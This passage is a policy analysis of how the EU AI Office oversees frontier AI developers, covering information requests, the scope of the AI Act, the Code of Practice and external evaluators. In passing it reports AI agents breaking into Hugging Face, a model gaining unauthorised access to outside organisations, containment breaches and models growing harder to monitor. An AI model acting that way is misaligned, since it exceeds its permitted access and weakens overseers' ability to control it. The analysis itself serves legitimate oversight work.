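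By October it was clear that both companies had received requests. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, connects the requests to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

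More questions followed in November, some from the scientific panel. The European Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

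There is no public sign that the Commission has gone further. In September Regnier had said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

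Four months is not long, though. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor also notes that the AI Office prefers to start with informal compliance talks.

Staffing may be the tighter limit. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) put the responsible unit at 36 people in July, about one for each provider that received a request in August. Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030. The Commission can hire outside experts and can appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for applications. But few people are qualified to test frontier models, and the Commission must consider any contracts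 they have had with providers in the previous 12 months.

### Does the Act reach unreleased models?

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models internally. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such an incident, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The argument against applying the Act to the model behind the break-in is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Article 2(8) also excludes such models from the whole Act. Huxiu adds that a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market, and describes this one as a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The European Commission could not solve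 this by designating the model, because it can designate only what the Act defines as a general-purpose model. Designation may not work for ESM3 for the same reason.

Other parts of the Act suggest that duties apply throughout a model's life, as does the Commission's practice of treating everything from pre-training onwards as work on one model. Article 55 covers risks that arise during development, and notice is usually due before training starts. That early notice would make little sense if the exclusion applied to every model until its release.

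Recital 97 partly supports both sides. It repeats the exclusion, but only for models whose sole purpose before release is research, development and prototyping, and it provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

The most workable reading is that the duties apply during development if the company intends to place the model on the EU market, but not if it keeps the model for internal research. The duties would then depend heavily on the company's intentions, which are hard to check and can change. This reading would also leave out models used only in-house, however capable they are.

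The facts of the break-in may be less of a problem for the Commission than Huxiu suggests. Stan reports that two models took part, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion for pre-release research would not apply to it. OpenAI also notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, according to a report that Euractiv links to. However, a company might do that as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

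The Commission can make some progress without settling the point. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the market, and how a company contains and monitors its experimental models is evidence of how well it manages the risks of its released ones. The November questions about changes to risk assessment and security fit this approach. The approach would not work against a developer that had never offered a model in the EU.

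## The Code of Practice and the dispute over external review

In 2026, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about external evaluation, among other subjects. Article 55 does not mention external evaluation, and the detailed rule on it comes from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code over nine months, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and it sets out a procedure for meeting the broad duties in Article 55.

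### The procedure

1. The provider writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess and reduce risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.
2. The provider identifies the systemic risks the model could pose and writes scenarios for how each might come about.
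3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering other evidence and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework.
5. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.
6. It explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office.

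Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, where persuasion or deception distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

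Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights or public health.

The provider itself makes the most important judgement, which is how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company might, for instance, set one tier at giving a novice real help with a known pathogen and a higher tier at helping an expert design a new pathogen. It has to justify its tiers and leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. But because the chapter does not fix the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite decisions about release while both following the Code.

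The Model Report is the AI Office's main chance to question that judgement. In it, the provider must explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can interpret the results for itself. The report is due by the time the model is released, although a provider acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The provider does not need the AI Office to approve the report before release. For its most capable models, the provider normally updates the report at least every six months.

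The chapter also sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. They are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

One way for a developer to satisfy the rule on responsibilities requires, among other things, that the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development, though that executive still works for the developer. A study in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that this rule needs clarification more than the rest of the commitment it belongs to.

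### Why following the Code is not proof of compliance

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only the harmonised standard would give providers a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act", and the final version kept this reservation.

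*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) overstates the Code's legal effect when it describes the Code as creating "a presumption of compliance". A company can point to the Code as evidence, but the Commission could still find that the company broke the law, for example because its risk tiers were too lax.

### Who signed and who refused

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

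Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that the Code would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that build on it. The Commission replied that companies that did not sign would have to show compliance by other means and might face closer scrutiny.

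Refusing to sign the Code does not change a provider's duties under the Act, only how it proves compliance. Providers are free to use other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code. Under Article 101, it also takes commitments made in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

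Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so it has until August 2027 to bring the model into compliance. Any new model above the threshold that Meta places on the EU market must comply from the start.

### The rule on external evaluators

Besides testing the model itself, a signatory must have adequately qualified, independent external evaluators test it for each systemic risk as part of the full assessment before release. There are two exceptions:

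- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and there must be no other reason to think the risk has materially increased.
- The provider fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying those it finds. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

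A provider that uses either exception must justify doing so in its Model Report. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. If they need access to confidential commercial information, they must agree to protect it. "Independent external" means they do not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and the provider does not control their conclusions.

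The first exception mostly helps companies behind the frontier, since a model that clearly outperforms its predecessors cannot meet the benchmark test. But it is generous to those companies, because the reference model can be one from before July 2025 that never went through the Code's procedure. The second exception is the bigger weakness, because the provider judges whether the candidate evaluators are good enough, and the AI Office may learn of the failed search only when the model is released.

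After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that meet the first exception are again exempt. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

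### How the rule changed

The second draft already suggested that a model similar to an existing one might not need outside assessment. It also named the AI Office as a potential evaluator, which worried some participants. In the third draft, the chairs clarified that companies could choose any assessor who met the criteria. The rule then changed again:

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
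|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' task before release | Assess the systemic risks, including by testing the model | Test the model |
| Start | 2 November 2025 | No separate date |
| Example of an adequate search | Public call of at least two weeks | Public call of 20 business days |
| Who qualifies | Assessors whom the AI Office recognises, or others who meet the criteria | Evaluators who meet the criteria |
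| Access after release | Free research access to the released model and to versions without certain safeguards | The same kinds of model, plus their written reasoning where available |
| Normal limit on delaying publication | 30 days | 30 business days |

The change in the first row matters most. An outside risk assessment could have covered the company's whole argument that its model was safe enough to release, whereas a model evaluation supplies evidence for that argument, which the company then interprets.

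### Industry's objections

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, criticised the external assessments in the third draft as burdensome. The European Commission's draft records more specific complaints from the consultation without naming who made them.

One industry complaint about external review was that outside evaluators might not respect trade secrets. The Code's chairs answered that a provider could turn away an evaluator who refused to protect confidential information, even if this left the provider with no qualified evaluator. This largely settles the complaint in industry's favour.

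Security is a harder problem because good testing may require access to a model's internal workings or to a version without safeguards, and giving more people that access increases the chances of theft or misuse. The final chapter requires suitable protections, which reduce this risk but don't remove it.

External testing can also delay a release. The chapter treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, so a public call of the same length followed by testing would take about eight weeks. A company can avoid much of the delay by looking for evaluators while it is still training the model.

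Participants also complained that there were too few mature evaluators. In response, the third draft added the grace period until November 2025, and the final version added the exception for a failed search. The field has grown enough for the AI Office to select 20 organisations for a workshop on evaluators in July 2026, and 19 took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Not all of them could necessarily test every kind of risk. Virkkunen said in October that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing took skilled people, experience and time (InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026)).

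Industry's best objection is the legal one, that the Act does not require external review. Article 55 does not oblige providers to use external evaluators, and Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing". The AI Office reads more into Article 55(1)(b) than its text contains when it describes external evaluators as a key element of risk assessment "as set out in" that provision.

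The point matters little in practice for signatories, because they accepted the rule voluntarily, but it matters more for Meta, which did not sign. Article 55 also requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art. If outside testing becomes normal among frontier developers, a company that does without it will find it harder to show that its own methods are adequate.

### Developers as judges of their own models

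The civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain make the opposite complaint in their November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell also joined. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those claims, including figures for training compute and evaluation results.

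The Commission already has the legal power to demand information and test models, so the proposal would mainly give it the staff and technical means to do so.

Martino Lena doubts that more testers would be enough, because they would still grade models against standards that the developers set. One of her examples is OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI scored it as having succeeded, assuming it could have done the task. This is cautious, but it still involves choosing which kind of error to prefer. OpenAI also released the model after reporting that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's alignment as a safeguard. Better tests could not settle whether releasing it on that basis was acceptable.

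She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make such judgements, so that the Office can compare their choices. Developers must already justify release in detail in the Model Report, but only the AI Office receives the full version. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Her proposal would therefore benefit outside critics most.

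The AI Office is working on the narrower problem of how to tell whether an evaluator is competent and independent. At the July workshop it proposed a scoring system for both. Participants were broadly positive but wanted clearer criteria, especially for financial and management independence. Such independence is difficult to define when the company being tested chooses the evaluator and may also pay it. An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody interferes with its conclusions.

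### Evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator is also external to the provider, but has employee-like access to the provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could examine models that the provider uses only internally, and see how the provider handles incidents. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, which an evaluator who receives only a finished model would not see.

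Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this approach on 12 September 2026. The outside teams would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of internal risk staff, and would be free to publish their findings. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objects that much of what Amodei describes has been binding in the EU since August 2025. That is true of risk assessment and adversarial testing, but hosting outside evaluators in this way is voluntary under both the Act and the Code. Martino Lena points out that, days before Amodei made the commitment, Anthropic had withheld pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK's AI Security Institute.

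The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November, cites proposals by Apollo Research, the AI Evaluator Forum and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It leaves the main questions open, including who should grade the evaluators, whether access should cover training data and unreleased models, and when a company may redact or delay a report. The call also raises cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators, because people who spend months working alongside a company's staff may come to share its outlook.

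### Testing by public authorities

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The teams could have the same access as embedded evaluators, but they would answer to a public authority and the company would not choose them. The Commission can already test models, but only for a particular evaluation, so a permanent presence would probably need the company's consent or a change in the law. On 1 December, Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, called on the EU to act together and seek an international agreement on safe AI development, as Ancsy (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán*.

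In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down, and called for international work on testing (The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026)).

The EU's experience with Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows how slow voluntary access can be. Anthropic released the model to selected partners in June 2026, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access only in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that negotiations took five months, while Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI*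 (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access three months earlier. The EU still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1 at that point.

Part of the delay was probably outside Anthropic's control. In June the US government ordered the company, on national-security grounds, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced model, which also shut out ENISA (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The Commission's formal powers would not necessarily solve this problem, because an American provider might be unable to comply with both a Commission evaluation and a similar US order.
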